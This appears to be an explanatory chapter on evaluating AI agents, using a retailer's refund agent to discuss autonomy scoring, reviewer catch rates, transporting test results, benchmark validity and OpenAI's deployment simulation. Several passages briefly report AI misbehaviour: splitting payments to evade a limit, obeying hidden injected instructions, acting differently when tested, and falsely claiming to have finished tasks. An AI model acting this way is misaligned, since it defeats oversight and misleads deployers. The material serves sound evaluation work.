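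The retailer can combine the two schemes by recording a level and an authority for each kind of request, such as "level 4, up to $200 per order". The authority should cover what the agent may promise as well as what it may pay, because a promise can cost the retailer money even if the agent has no payment tool, as happened with Air Canada's chatbot. A follow-up playbook, the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), extends authority to speaking on the organisation's behalf and making binding commitments.

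### Scoring autonomy from code

Classifying agents by talking to the people who run them is impractical for someone who has to compare hundreds. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) propose reading the scaffold's code instead. They developed the method on AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, and scored each application on five attributes. Two of these, actions and environment, determine the application's impact, or the consequences it can have. The other three determine how much oversight people have. The rater scores each attribute by finding a particular setting in the code and reading the level from it.

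| Attribute | Setting to find | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Code execution | Off | Off, but with ready-made tools | On |
| Environment | Container and browser | In a container, no browser | In a container, with a browser | No container |
| Orchestration | Cap on rounds or automatic replies | One round at most | Several rounds, with a cap | No cap |
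| Human in the loop | Human input | After every step | Only to end the run, or mixed | Never |
| Observability | Logs and displays | A display for users | Logs only | Neither |

A container is a sealed-off part of a computer, so code running inside it can't directly alter the rest of the machine. An agent that can write and run its own code gets the highest score for actions because it can do almost anything software can.

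Three researchers scored ten applications and agreed on a result for each. Eight applications could run arbitrary code, seven ran outside a container, and seven never consulted a user. Only three had no cap on how long their agents could interact, and all ten kept at least some logs. Most developers had left AutoGen's default settings for human oversight in place, which suggests that whoever chooses the defaults greatly influences how much autonomy agents have.

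The raters' agreement was reasonable overall, at 0.64 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It was only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools, which a search for AutoGen's settings won't find. Cihon and colleagues also describe two applications, Dream Team and GraphRag_Ollama, as each having one sub-agent that involves a person and others that don't. The scoring rules put such mixed cases in the middle, but the consensus scores rate Dream Team as never consulting a user and GraphRag_Ollama as always consulting one.

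The method is attractive because nobody has to run the agent. An evaluator can learn that a refund agent has no payment limit without letting it issue a refund, and can check each new version as soon as the developer has written it. Reading code also takes little enough effort to repeat across many applications, and Cihon and colleagues suggest that AI graders could eventually do most of it. The retailer may not be able to see a vendor's code, but it can ask for the same settings: the tools, the payment limit, the actions that need approval, the cap on retries and the logs.

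Code inspection misses whatever appears only when the agent runs. Inspecting a refund agent's code won't reveal that the agent splits a payment to get under the limit, that it behaves differently when the order database is slow, or that customers have started writing longer emails because long ones seem to work. It also can't show how much a human in the loop contributes. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after each mouse click, and conclude that the answer might depend on the actions. The human who replies to a refund agent after every step might even be the customer.

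Feng and colleagues make a similar criticism and propose running the agent with a person on standby, which they call an assisted evaluation. The tester chooses a pass mark and first runs the tasks without helping the agent. If the agent reaches the pass mark, it is at level 5. If it doesn't, the tester repeats the tasks with approvals only, then with advice, and so on until the agent passes, and assigns the level that matches the least involvement it needed.

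Feng and colleagues describe autonomy as a design decision, but this procedure measures how much help the agent needs, which is closer to capability. An agent that could pass every task alone would get level 5 even if its developer had designed it to ask permission at every step. The retailer can still use the procedure to decide how much autonomy to allow. If the pass mark is 98% and the agent reaches it on old requests only when staff answer its questions, the retailer should consider level 3 at most.

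### What people allow agents to do

Anthropic's study, published in February 2026, measured autonomy in real use. The most detailed data come from Claude Code, its programming agent. A turn starts when Claude Code begins to work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Because the increase was smooth across model releases, Anthropic infers that greater capability was not the only cause. Users may have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious tasks. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

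By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by about 750 sessions. Some of the increase may come from who keeps using the product, because people who reach 750 sessions are probably keener on agents than people who stop after 20. Even so, if a company gives its staff the choice, many of them will probably turn approvals off.

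The 45 minutes is how long the agent actually ran, whereas METR's time horizons, which people also use to describe autonomy, measure a task's difficulty by how long it would take a human. At the time of the study, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours, at a 50% success rate. If an agent takes ten minutes to do a job that would take a human five hours, METR counts it as five hours and Anthropic counts it as ten minutes. A faster model would shorten the turn without making the task any easier. METR's tests also have no user who interrupts and no real consequences.

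Anthropic acknowledges all of this but still concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The evidence for that is weaker than the gap between five hours and 45 minutes suggests, because few businesses would say that an agent can "handle" tasks it fails half the time. Data from Anthropic's own staff support the conclusion better. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude did the scoring, and the staff were experts in the product.

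The study is less informative about refunds, because nearly half of the actions it recorded through Anthropic's public interface were software engineering and no more than a few percent were customer service. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, but Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which the refund agent would do 10,000 times a month.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction led to about 10 actions on average, with about 5 for novices and 12 for experts, so the amount of work the same product does between instructions varies with the user's expertise.

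In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that on most of its paid plans, an automatic classifier would by default decide which commands to allow, instead of the user. Customers who had assessed the product in July, assuming that a person approved each command, now had a more autonomous product unless they changed the setting back.

The agent's autonomy six months after launch may therefore differ from what the retailer assessed beforehand. The vendor can change a default, a manager can raise the payment limit to clear a backlog, and staff can gradually stop reading the agent's output. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, which would lapse when its tools or environment change. A certificate would lapse if the agent gained a new payment tool, but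 not if staff stopped reading its output, because its tools and environment would be the same. The retailer should lock the settings that staff don't need to change and test the agent at the highest autonomy that the remaining settings allow.

### Errors that get past review

Review stops an error only if the reviewer notices it. If e is the agent's error rate and d is the share of errors that reviewers catch, the rate of errors that take effect is

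e × (1 − d)

If the agent misreads the return rules in 200 requests a month and staff catch 90% of the misreadings, 20 take effect. If they catch half, 100 do, and if they catch 5%, 190 do.

The formula also shows how a better agent can make results worse. Suppose the retailer's old agent made errors in 5% of requests and staff caught 80% of those errors, so 100 errors a month took effect. If a new agent makes errors in only 2% of requests, but staff relax and catch only 40% of them, 120 errors take effect. Staff would need to catch more than half of the new agent's errors for the retailer to end up with fewer than before.

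A high catch rate isn't enough either, since staff could catch every error by rejecting every decision. If reviewers also reject a share r of the agent's correct decisions, and every rejection reverses the outcome, the rate of wrong outcomes becomes e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × r. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct ratings. At those rates, the retailer's staff would miss 112 of 200 errors and object to 980 of 9,800 correct decisions. If they reversed every decision they objected to, wrong outcomes would rise from 200 to 1,092. A second look before reversing a decision would avoid most of this increase but take some staff time.

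Large errors are easier to catch. The experts in *EduPanel* noticed 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors. Staff will probably spot a $300 refund for a $30 item more often than a $36 refund for the same item.

### Whether reviewers catch less as they come to trust the system

The most direct evidence comes from tests Anthropic ran before it changed the default. According to Hyrax, a website that covered the change, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish a comparison that favoured its classifier, and computer commands are harder to judge than refunds. But the decline within a session is worrying for the retailer, whose staff would reach 50 prompts in under an hour if they reviewed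 sixty drafts an hour.

Anthropic also found that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't mean users are careless. Similarly, a reviewer who approves 98% of an agent's refund decisions may be doing the job perfectly if 98% of those decisions are right.

The same ambiguity affects the longest study of real reviewers. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had proposed to open-source projects, with 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in people's earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones, and the share of reviews requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of people's reviews.

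Reviewers may have been right to approve more of the agents' code because the agents had improved. Yu and colleagues can't rule this out, since they have no direct measure of code quality, but they do have some evidence against it. Approval was much more closely related to how many reviews a person had done than to the date, whereas improving agents should have raised approval among new and experienced reviewers alike. Approval of human programmers' code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. People who became more approving also tended to comment less. Together, these findings are decent evidence that scrutiny declined, but they don't show how many more errors got through.

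Two experiments help explain why errors get through. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI model's two best answers to questions on which its confidence was low. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a reviewer was told that a drafter made errors in 3% of documents, when the true rate was 30%. The reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, but always looked something up when it knew the true rate. The reviewer was a language model with the costs of checking written into its instructions, so the result supports the logic that trust reduces checking but can't be used to estimate how much less the retailer's staff would check.

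Experienced users of Claude Code approve more actions automatically than new users, but they also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible for programming, where a task can take many minutes and people can test the result before releasing it. Supervising refunds this way is harder, because each takes a single payment and the customer may have the money before staff notice a mistake. Holding payments until the evening would make it more realistic.

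Better approval prompts could also help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. A refund screen should therefore show the amount, the order and the reason for the refund, and the retailer should ask for approval only when a person's judgment is likely to change the outcome. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users rejected 39% of plans but only about 3% of individual permission prompts, which suggests that people do read requests when the decision matters.

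The retailer can measure the catch rate by planting errors. It takes 100 old requests, writes a wrong decision for each, and mixes them with genuine drafts over a few weeks without telling reviewers which are which. If staff catch 70, the catch rate is about 70%, give or take 9 points. *Counting the Bandages* warns that planted errors can overstate how well reviewers detect natural ones, so the retailer should copy mistakes the agent made in testing. It should also keep planted errors rare, because staff will look harder if they find them often. The retailer has to stop planted refunds before any money is paid out, and should repeat the check every few months.

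## Carrying test results over to the intended setting

The retailer can measure in its own office how many errors its staff catch, but it still relies on the vendor's test for the agent's error rate. That test used other customers' requests, and the mix probably differed from the retailer's own. The retailer can correct for this difference with simple arithmetic.

### Reweighting a test score

Suppose the vendor repeats its test with the time limit, effort setting and scoring rule that the retailer asked for, and the 95% falls to 90.2% over 3,000 runs. The vendor also supplies separate results for three kinds of request. Simple requests require checking only the order and the rules, incomplete requests lack something such as an order number, and in disputed requests the customer's account contradicts the records. The retailer sorts a sample of its own requests in the same way and finds that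 a tenth fit none of these descriptions, including returns from abroad and gifts bought with store credit.

To predict the agent's success rate at the retailer, S, multiply its success rate on each kind of request in the test, sₖ, by that kind's share of the retailer's requests, wₖ, and add up the results:

S = Σₖ wₖ × sₖ

| Kind of request | Share of the test | Success in the test | Share at the retailer | Contribution to S |
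|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 70% | 96% | 50% | 48.00% |
| Incomplete | 20% | 85% | 25% | 21.25% |
| Disputed | 10% | 60% | 15% | 9.00% |
| Never tested | 0% | Unknown | 10% | 0% to 10% |
| All | 100% | 90.2% | 100% | 78.25% to 88.25% |

The bottom of the range assumes that the agent gets every request of an untested kind wrong, and the top assumes that it gets them all right. Even at the top, the agent's success rate is lower than in the test. A success rate of 90.2% would mean 980 wrong decisions a month, but the reweighted range means 1,175 to 2,175.

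The different mix of requests lowers success on the kinds that the test covered from 90.2% to 86.9%. The untested kinds matter more because they make the prediction uncertain by 10 points. If every run used a different request, chance adds about 1.2 points of error either way. Ten times as many runs of the same test would cut this error to 0.4 points but would not narrow the 10-point range from the untested kinds. 300 runs on requests of those kinds would narrow that range to about 1 point.

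The retailer's own figures can also be wrong. The prediction falls by 0.36 points for each percentage point of requests that turns out to be disputed instead of simple. The retailer could also sort requests more finely to make it more plausible that the requests within each kind are alike. But if the vendor divides 3,000 runs among 30 kinds, each kind gets 100 runs, and a success rate of 85% is then uncertain by 7 points either way.

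### When reweighting is justified

The calculation assumes that the agent's success rate on each kind of request will be the same at the retailer as in the test. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when researchers can rely on an assumption like this. They call a result transportable if someone can compute it for a new population from an experiment on the old population and ordinary observations of both. In their example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles, measure a treatment's effect in each age group, and want to predict its effect in New York City, where people are older. The researchers would calculate

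P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

Here y is the outcome, z is age, and the asterisk marks New York. The term do(x) means that the experimenter assigns treatment x instead of letting people choose it. The retailer's calculation uses the same formula, with the agent as the treatment, a correct decision as the outcome, and the kind of request in place of age.

Demographers have made this adjustment for about a century. Pearl and Bareinboim added a way to check whether it is valid. The researcher draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, then adds a marker pointing to each variable that might work differently in the two places. In the age example, a marker points to age but none points to the outcome, because the researcher assumes that people of the same age respond alike in both cities. Reweighting by z is valid if z was settled before the treatment and if,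 among people with the same z and treatment, knowing their city wouldn't help predict the outcome.

The retailer can similarly ask whether knowing that a disputed request came from its own inbox, rather than from the vendor's test, would change the outcome it expects from the agent. If it would, the 60% doesn't carry over.

This check rules out some ways of sorting requests. In a second example, Pearl and Bareinboim replace age with language skills, which are related to age but have no effect on how people respond to the treatment. If New Yorkers' skills differ only because they learn languages younger, reweighting by language skills would introduce an error. The retailer could make the same mistake with email length. Suppose half of the long emails in the vendor's test were disputes. The agent got 60% of the disputes and 94% of the others right, so it scored 77% on long emails. The retailer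 gets many long emails because its customers write them with chatbots, and only a tenth of its long emails are disputes. Reweighting by length would predict that the agent gets 77% of them right, but it would get about 91% right.

Pearl and Bareinboim point out that the same data can fit both causal explanations, even though each requires a different formula. The retailer therefore can't detect the problem by counting emails and has to find out why its emails are longer.

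The weights also have to reflect the mix of requests the agent will receive. When the treatment affects z, the calculation needs the distribution of z after treatment, which Pearl and Bareinboim write as P\*(z | do(x)). Evaluators can't get this distribution from last year's emails, because deploying the agent may change the mix of requests.

Other differences are harmless. It doesn't matter if New Yorkers are more likely to seek the treatment, because the experimenter decided who received it in the trial. For the same reason, a test in which the agent has to handle every request is better evidence, in this respect, than a success rate from another shop's daily work, where staff may have given it only the easy requests.

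The conclusion depends on the diagram being right, which requires someone to know where the two settings might differ. If every part of the process might work differently, none of the test results carry over. Pearl and Bareinboim also remark that researchers prefer listing threats to validity over stating their assumptions, because a stated assumption invites criticism. The retailer should therefore ask the vendor to write down why it expects the same success rates in the retailer's shop, and show the answer to the people who run the warehouse.

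### What changes the success rates

The warehouse staff might reply that they record returns two days late. If the vendor's test database updated immediately, the agent was never tested on requests where the returned parcel was still missing from the records. Suppose this delay lowers its success on simple requests from 96% to 90%. Overall success then falls by 3 points, and reweighting the test results would not have predicted this drop. The retailer can fix this before launch by giving the vendor a copy of its order database that includes the delays.

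Test results also depend on the scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much, using 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks. It defined reliability as signal divided by signal plus noise, where signal is the differences in performance that would persist under new conditions. Reliability was 0.935 to 0.994 for identifying the best combination of model and scaffold, but 0.148 to 0.841 for identifying the best model across scaffolds.

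More tasks barely help with the second question. As the number of tasks grows, reliability approaches

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MA / n)

where σ²_M is the variance between models, σ²_MA is the variance that arises because some models suit some scaffolds better than others, and n is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal, a test with one scaffold can never exceed a reliability of 0.5, while four scaffolds raise the limit to 0.8. On these benchmarks, even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.097.

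A vendor that tested the complete agent it sells therefore has much better evidence than one that quotes the model developer's score. The estimates are rough, because many of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues also warn that a result can be reliable on new tasks like those in a benchmark even if the benchmark doesn't represent real use.

If customers start sending in more disputes, the retailer can put the new shares into the same formula. But customers can also change the success rates by adapting. If dishonest customers learn to leave out the detail that reveals a false claim, the 60% success rate for disputed requests is out of date, and the retailer needs new tests.

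The requests may come from customers' AI agents rather than from the customers themselves. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. In the first, one organisation controls all the agents. In the second, several organisations deploy agents under shared rules. In the third, an open environment, agents meet unknown counterparties with no common authority. The report includes refund disputes among its examples of the third, because AI agents acting for consumers send a growing share of the requests that businesses receive. Whenever a customer's agent writes in, the system includes a second agent that the retailer doesn't control, even if the retailer deployed only one.

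The retailer can't reliably tell when a customer is using an agent. It could provide a separate channel for agents, but nobody can force them to use it, and capable agents increasingly pass the puzzles that websites use to keep software out. A test with simulated human customers provides little evidence about how the system will handle this part of the real traffic, because an agent can reply within seconds at any hour and resend a refused claim in fifty wordings.

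Reid and colleagues cite experiments that suggest language models are too trusting of other agents. In one, adding a single persuasive, hostile agent to a multi-agent debate lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In another, agents playing the deceivers in a game about finding a hidden adversary won 70% of the time, although the game is roughly balanced for good human players. Neither experiment involved refunds, so the sizes of these effects don't carry over, but the results are still a good reason to include hostile agents in the retailer's tests.

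Finally, the agent may behave differently because it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often, so a test before deployment could miss a dangerous capability. The retailer can't correct for this by reweighting the vendor's data, because every run in it is a test run.

### Evaluating for an open environment

Reid and colleagues conclude from the problem of unknown counterparties that the less a deployer knows about the conditions an agent will work in, the more its evaluation has to rely on capability rather than propensity. This is because an agent's propensities depend on those conditions. An organisation that controls every agent can simulate the conditions, because it knows how each agent works. An organisation that shares a platform with others can't inspect their agents, so it has to use simulated counterparties that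 may be unrealistic, or arrange joint tests. In an open environment, any agent might take part and the environment keeps changing, so a propensity measured on past data may no longer hold.

For the retailer, this means estimating how much the agent could pay if somebody found the right words, rather than how often it will pay a false claim. If the agent can pay $200 per order on 10,000 orders a month, it could pay out $2 million a month. The retailer can reduce that amount without predicting anyone's behaviour. Ordinary refunds average $30 each and total about $10,000 a day, so a limit of $15,000 a day would leave room for them and cap the loss on any one day. Reid and colleagues recommend hard limits of this sort, together with tests in which people play a hostile counterparty.

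The argument is convincing for harms but much less so for benefits. An agent's capabilities show what might happen, and almost any useful agent could do something expensive. Staff could also approve refunds for their friends, though they mostly don't. A retailer that looked only at capability would probably refuse to give the agent any payment tool, and would lose most of the benefits it hoped for.

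Relying on capability also requires assumptions, because one example can prove that an agent can do something, but no number of tests can prove that it can't. Reid and colleagues make this point about counterparties that have a reason to hide what they can do, and it applies to some extent to the retailer's own agent. A permission is therefore a better basis for a limit than a failed attempt in a test. Someone might persuade the agent to pay $5,000 even if testers couldn't, but the payment won't go through if the payment system rejects that amount.

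The retailer does know something about its conditions. Half of its requests are simple, and most probably still come from ordinary people who want refunds. For those, it can use measured success rates, check them regularly, and reserve worst-case reasoning for what a hostile counterparty could do. Reid and colleagues suggest keeping the measurements current by comparing the agent with its own earlier performance, which reveals drift even when the environment is changing, and by updating the tests to match present conditions. In their example, a booking agent passes its evaluation in a marketplace with a handful of other agents, but six months later it may be competing with dozens for the same few slots.

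### How well benchmark results predict other results

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how AI systems perform in tests before deployment and how they perform in real use. Measuring this gap directly requires results for the same system in both settings, which researchers seldom have. More often, they compare two tests using a rank correlation, which is 1 if both tests put the systems in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. With five systems, swapping two neighbours in the order gives a correlation of 0.9. The correlation falls to 0.3 if the first-placed system drops to fourth, the third rises to first, and the fourth rises to third.

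*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Bandel and colleagues of six varied agent benchmarks. Rank correlations between the benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85, so an agent's rank on one could be a good guide to its rank on another or nearly useless. Bandel and colleagues concluded that current agent designs suit particular kinds of task and don't generalise robustly.

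Results can also fail to carry over within one domain. Patel and colleagues describe an industrial maintenance competition with 149 teams, a public leaderboard and a hidden final evaluation. In the planning track, the public and hidden rankings had a correlation of 0.69 among the 20 teams compared, and average scores fell by 11.3 points in the hidden evaluation. Those teams had only eight different public scores, so many were tied on the public leaderboard. In the execution track, the correlation was −0.13 among 13 teams, but with so few teams the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45.

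Patel and colleagues propose judging leaderboards by predictive validity, which they define as the correlation between an agent's rank on the tasks used for the leaderboard and its rank on other tasks. They suggest three tests, each harder than the last:

- Hold back a random part of the benchmark. Passing this means little, but failing it is damning.
- Rank the agents on some categories of task and check the ranking on another category. The retailer could rank them on clothing returns and check on electronics.
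- Change the wording without changing the right answer. The retailer could rephrase the email, rename the order, shift the dates or add an irrelevant story about the customer's holiday.

They would accept that their worry was misplaced if correlations were 0.85 or higher on at least two of the three. They haven't yet run the study, and their evidence comes mostly from one family of industrial tasks. The proposal is still sensible, and the retailer can run all three tests on its old requests.

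Benchmarks that resemble the intended work seem to predict it better. Model rankings on *AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark of how well models interpret images when acting as agents, had correlations of 0.44 to 0.67 with rankings on three general tests. Its spatial planning section, however, had a correlation of 0.895 with an interactive test of similar skills, across 12 models. This is encouraging for a retailer that can find a benchmark on handling refunds, though the evidence comes from only one matched pair of tests.

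Safety results carry over less well. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared how agent-safety benchmarks rank the same 18 models and found a median correlation of only 0.22. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ran 12 models on four such benchmarks and found no statistically significant correlation between any two. This is partly because the benchmarks measure different things. One measures how often an agent carries out a harmful request from its user, and another measures how often it obeys an attacker's instructions hidden in the material it reads. A model that reliably refuses harmful requests may still obey hidden instructions, so a claim that one model is the safest needs to specify the danger. For refunds, hidden instructions are probably the more important danger.

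*Safety, or Just Capability?* also shows how unreliable small comparisons are. Two of its safety measures had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. The execution result from the maintenance competition deserves the same caution because the competition had only 13 teams.

### Why the retailer needs more than a ranking

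Rankings are easier to predict than scores. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, used eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds to study whether a small part of a benchmark could stand in for the whole. With the best way of choosing tasks for each benchmark, the rank correlation with the full benchmark stayed between 0.90 and 0.96, even for new scaffolds and later agents. Predictions of scores were less reliable. Their R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, was 0.90 in the easiest comparison, 0.65 for new scaffolds and 0.54 when the method had to predict a random fifth of the agents.

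Ndzomga predicted rankings on the same benchmark that the small test set came from, so this result is consistent with the much lower correlations between different benchmarks. Rankings can stay the same with a new scaffold or a shorter test and still change when the work is different.

Rankings hold up better than scores because new conditions can lower every agent's score without changing the order. Suppose two agents get 90% and 85% of requests right in a test, but 75% and 70% at the retailer, whose staff get 80% of the same requests right. The better agent in the test is still better at the retailer, but whether the retailer should deploy it depends on how much it saves and what the extra mistakes cost. The retailer needs absolute success rates to work this out. It also needs absolute figures to check the agent against its limits on severe harm and to decide how many staff it needs to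 correct mistakes.

Ndzomga recommends running new agents only on tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed. Tasks that all agents pass or all agents fail don't distinguish between them. In the standard statistical model, a task with pass rate p provides information in proportion to p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50%. The rule cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and preserved rankings better than choosing tasks at random. Ndzomga says the rule doesn't suit anyone who needs to make claims about absolute capability.

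In the refund example, the rule would drop nearly all the simple requests, which are half of the retailer's work, if other agents pass about as many of them as this one does (96%). The savings are also small. On tau-bench's airline tasks, the closest to refunds, the shorter test saved a median of $9.80 per agent. A retailer choosing among 20 vendors might still use a short test to pick three, then test those three on a sample that matches its own mix of requests.

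### Predicting success from what a task demands

A ranking and a reweighted average both leave out the tenth of requests that the vendor never tested. One way to estimate performance on those requests is to break tasks down into the abilities they require, because an untested task may require the same abilities as tested ones. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) presents a method for this called ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels.

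The method starts with a set of written rubrics, each describing levels of one general demand, such as a kind of reasoning or knowledge. An evaluator uses the rubrics to rate every task in a collection of existing benchmarks. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, who describe the method in their work on propensities, explain that the ratings concern what a fully competent solver would need to answer correctly. This puts very different tasks on the same scales. It also shows what a benchmark measures, since a supposed test of reasoning may mostly demand knowledge.

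The evaluator then runs a model on these tasks and measures how its success changes as each demand rises, which gives a profile of its abilities. Finally, the evaluator trains a separate program, called an assessor, to predict from a task's demand levels whether the model will succeed. The assessor also accounts for how easy the answer is to guess, which matters for refunds because an agent that chooses between "pay" and "refuse" at random will get about half of its decisions right.

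A formula with a single scale illustrates the idea, though the real method uses many scales:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(demand − ability))

Suppose the agent's ability at combining several rules is 4. Requests about gifts bought with store credit require level 2, so the agent has an 88% chance of handling each one correctly. Returns from abroad require level 5 because they involve customs charges and foreign consumer law, so its chance is 27%. If the untested requests are half gifts and half foreign returns, the agent gets about 57% of them right. Its predicted success at the retailer is then 84.0%, rather than anywhere from 78.25% to 88.25%. The retailer also learns which requests its staff should keep handling.

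Demand levels may be a better basis for carrying results over than a shop's names for its requests. "Disputed" can mean a missing parcel in one shop and a forged receipt in another, much as the same language skills meant different ages in Pearl and Bareinboim's two cities. If the demands determine whether the model succeeds, knowing where a request came from adds nothing, and the condition for reweighting holds. But this is a strong assumption. Bengio and colleagues describe current abilities as "jagged" because leading systems succeed at some difficult tasks and fail at others that seem simpler. Profiles can explain this only if the scales include whatever makes the seemingly simple tasks hard for a machine.

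Zhou and colleagues report high predictive power on individual tasks that were new to the assessor, including new kinds of task and new benchmarks. An accuracy figure for such predictions should be compared with the accuracy of always predicting the most common outcome. If an agent succeeds on 90% of requests, a program that always predicts success is right 90% of the time but never identifies a failure.

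For agents, the method has more serious limits. The ratings describe the prompt, but much of what makes an agent's task hard comes later, such as when the database times out or the customer changes their story. Small failures also add up, so an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time and can't recover from mistakes completes a 20-step task only 67% of the time. Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems still have difficulty recovering from basic errors in long workflows. The profile describes a model, but Hardy and colleagues found that the ranking of models can depend heavily on the scaffold. It also leaves out propensities, which the retailer has to measure separately.

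To check the predictions cheaply, the retailer could take 100 old requests of the untested kinds, have their demands rated, write down the predicted result for each, and then run the agent on them. If the predictions separate the failures from the successes, the retailer has some reason to trust them for requests it can't yet test, such as those from a country where it plans to open next year. For requests it already receives, running the agent on a few hundred of them is a more direct test.

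## Forecasting behaviour by replaying past conversations

OpenAI also tests unreleased models on real requests from users, using far more of them than any retailer has. In this method, which it calls deployment simulation, OpenAI takes conversations that users had with the current model, removes the last reply from each, has the unreleased model write a new one, and counts how often the new replies are bad. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with what happened after release.

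Most safety tests use prompts chosen because they are difficult. If a model fails 5% of them, nobody can tell from that how often it will fail in ordinary use. A random sample of real conversations contains difficult ones in the right proportion, so it needs no reweighting as long as future conversations resemble past ones.

### The five steps

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete everything after it.
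2. Have the candidate model, the one awaiting release, write the next reply under conditions as close as possible to real use.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. OpenAI uses an automated auditor for this.
4. Add any important discoveries to the list, freeze the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and count. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
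5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

Williams and colleagues write r(X → Y) for the rate of a given misbehaviour when model X answers conversations recorded with model Y. They use this rate to predict r(X), the rate when X is in real use. The comparison in step 5 shows whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecasts were.

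The simulation covers only one reply, so if the new model's answer would have annoyed the user, the data doesn't include the user's angry response. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates, at least for ChatGPT.

### How OpenAI tested its forecasts

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in their "Thinking" versions, which reason before they reply. The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging delusions, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies.

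The sample left out business accounts, conversations with attachments, users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data, and everything sent through the programming interface. Vendors typically build refund agents on that interface, so the measured rates are weak evidence of how such agents behave.

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one.

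The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, which the main analysis uses. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so these forecasts were blind to the results even though they were made after the launch. The forecasts for earlier releases were retrospective.

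### Predicting which way a rate will move

Nine kinds of harmful content and three changes of model gave 27 cases in which to compare the simulation with challenging prompts. In 13 of them, the actual rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of those 13, and the challenging prompts in 7.

The simulation's advantage is clear but smaller than it looks. Three of the six misses for the challenging prompts concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the method predicted no change, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. With small changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of the 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16. Only 4 of the 13 large changes came from GPT-5.4, the release with blind forecasts. The simulation got all four right and the challenging prompts two.

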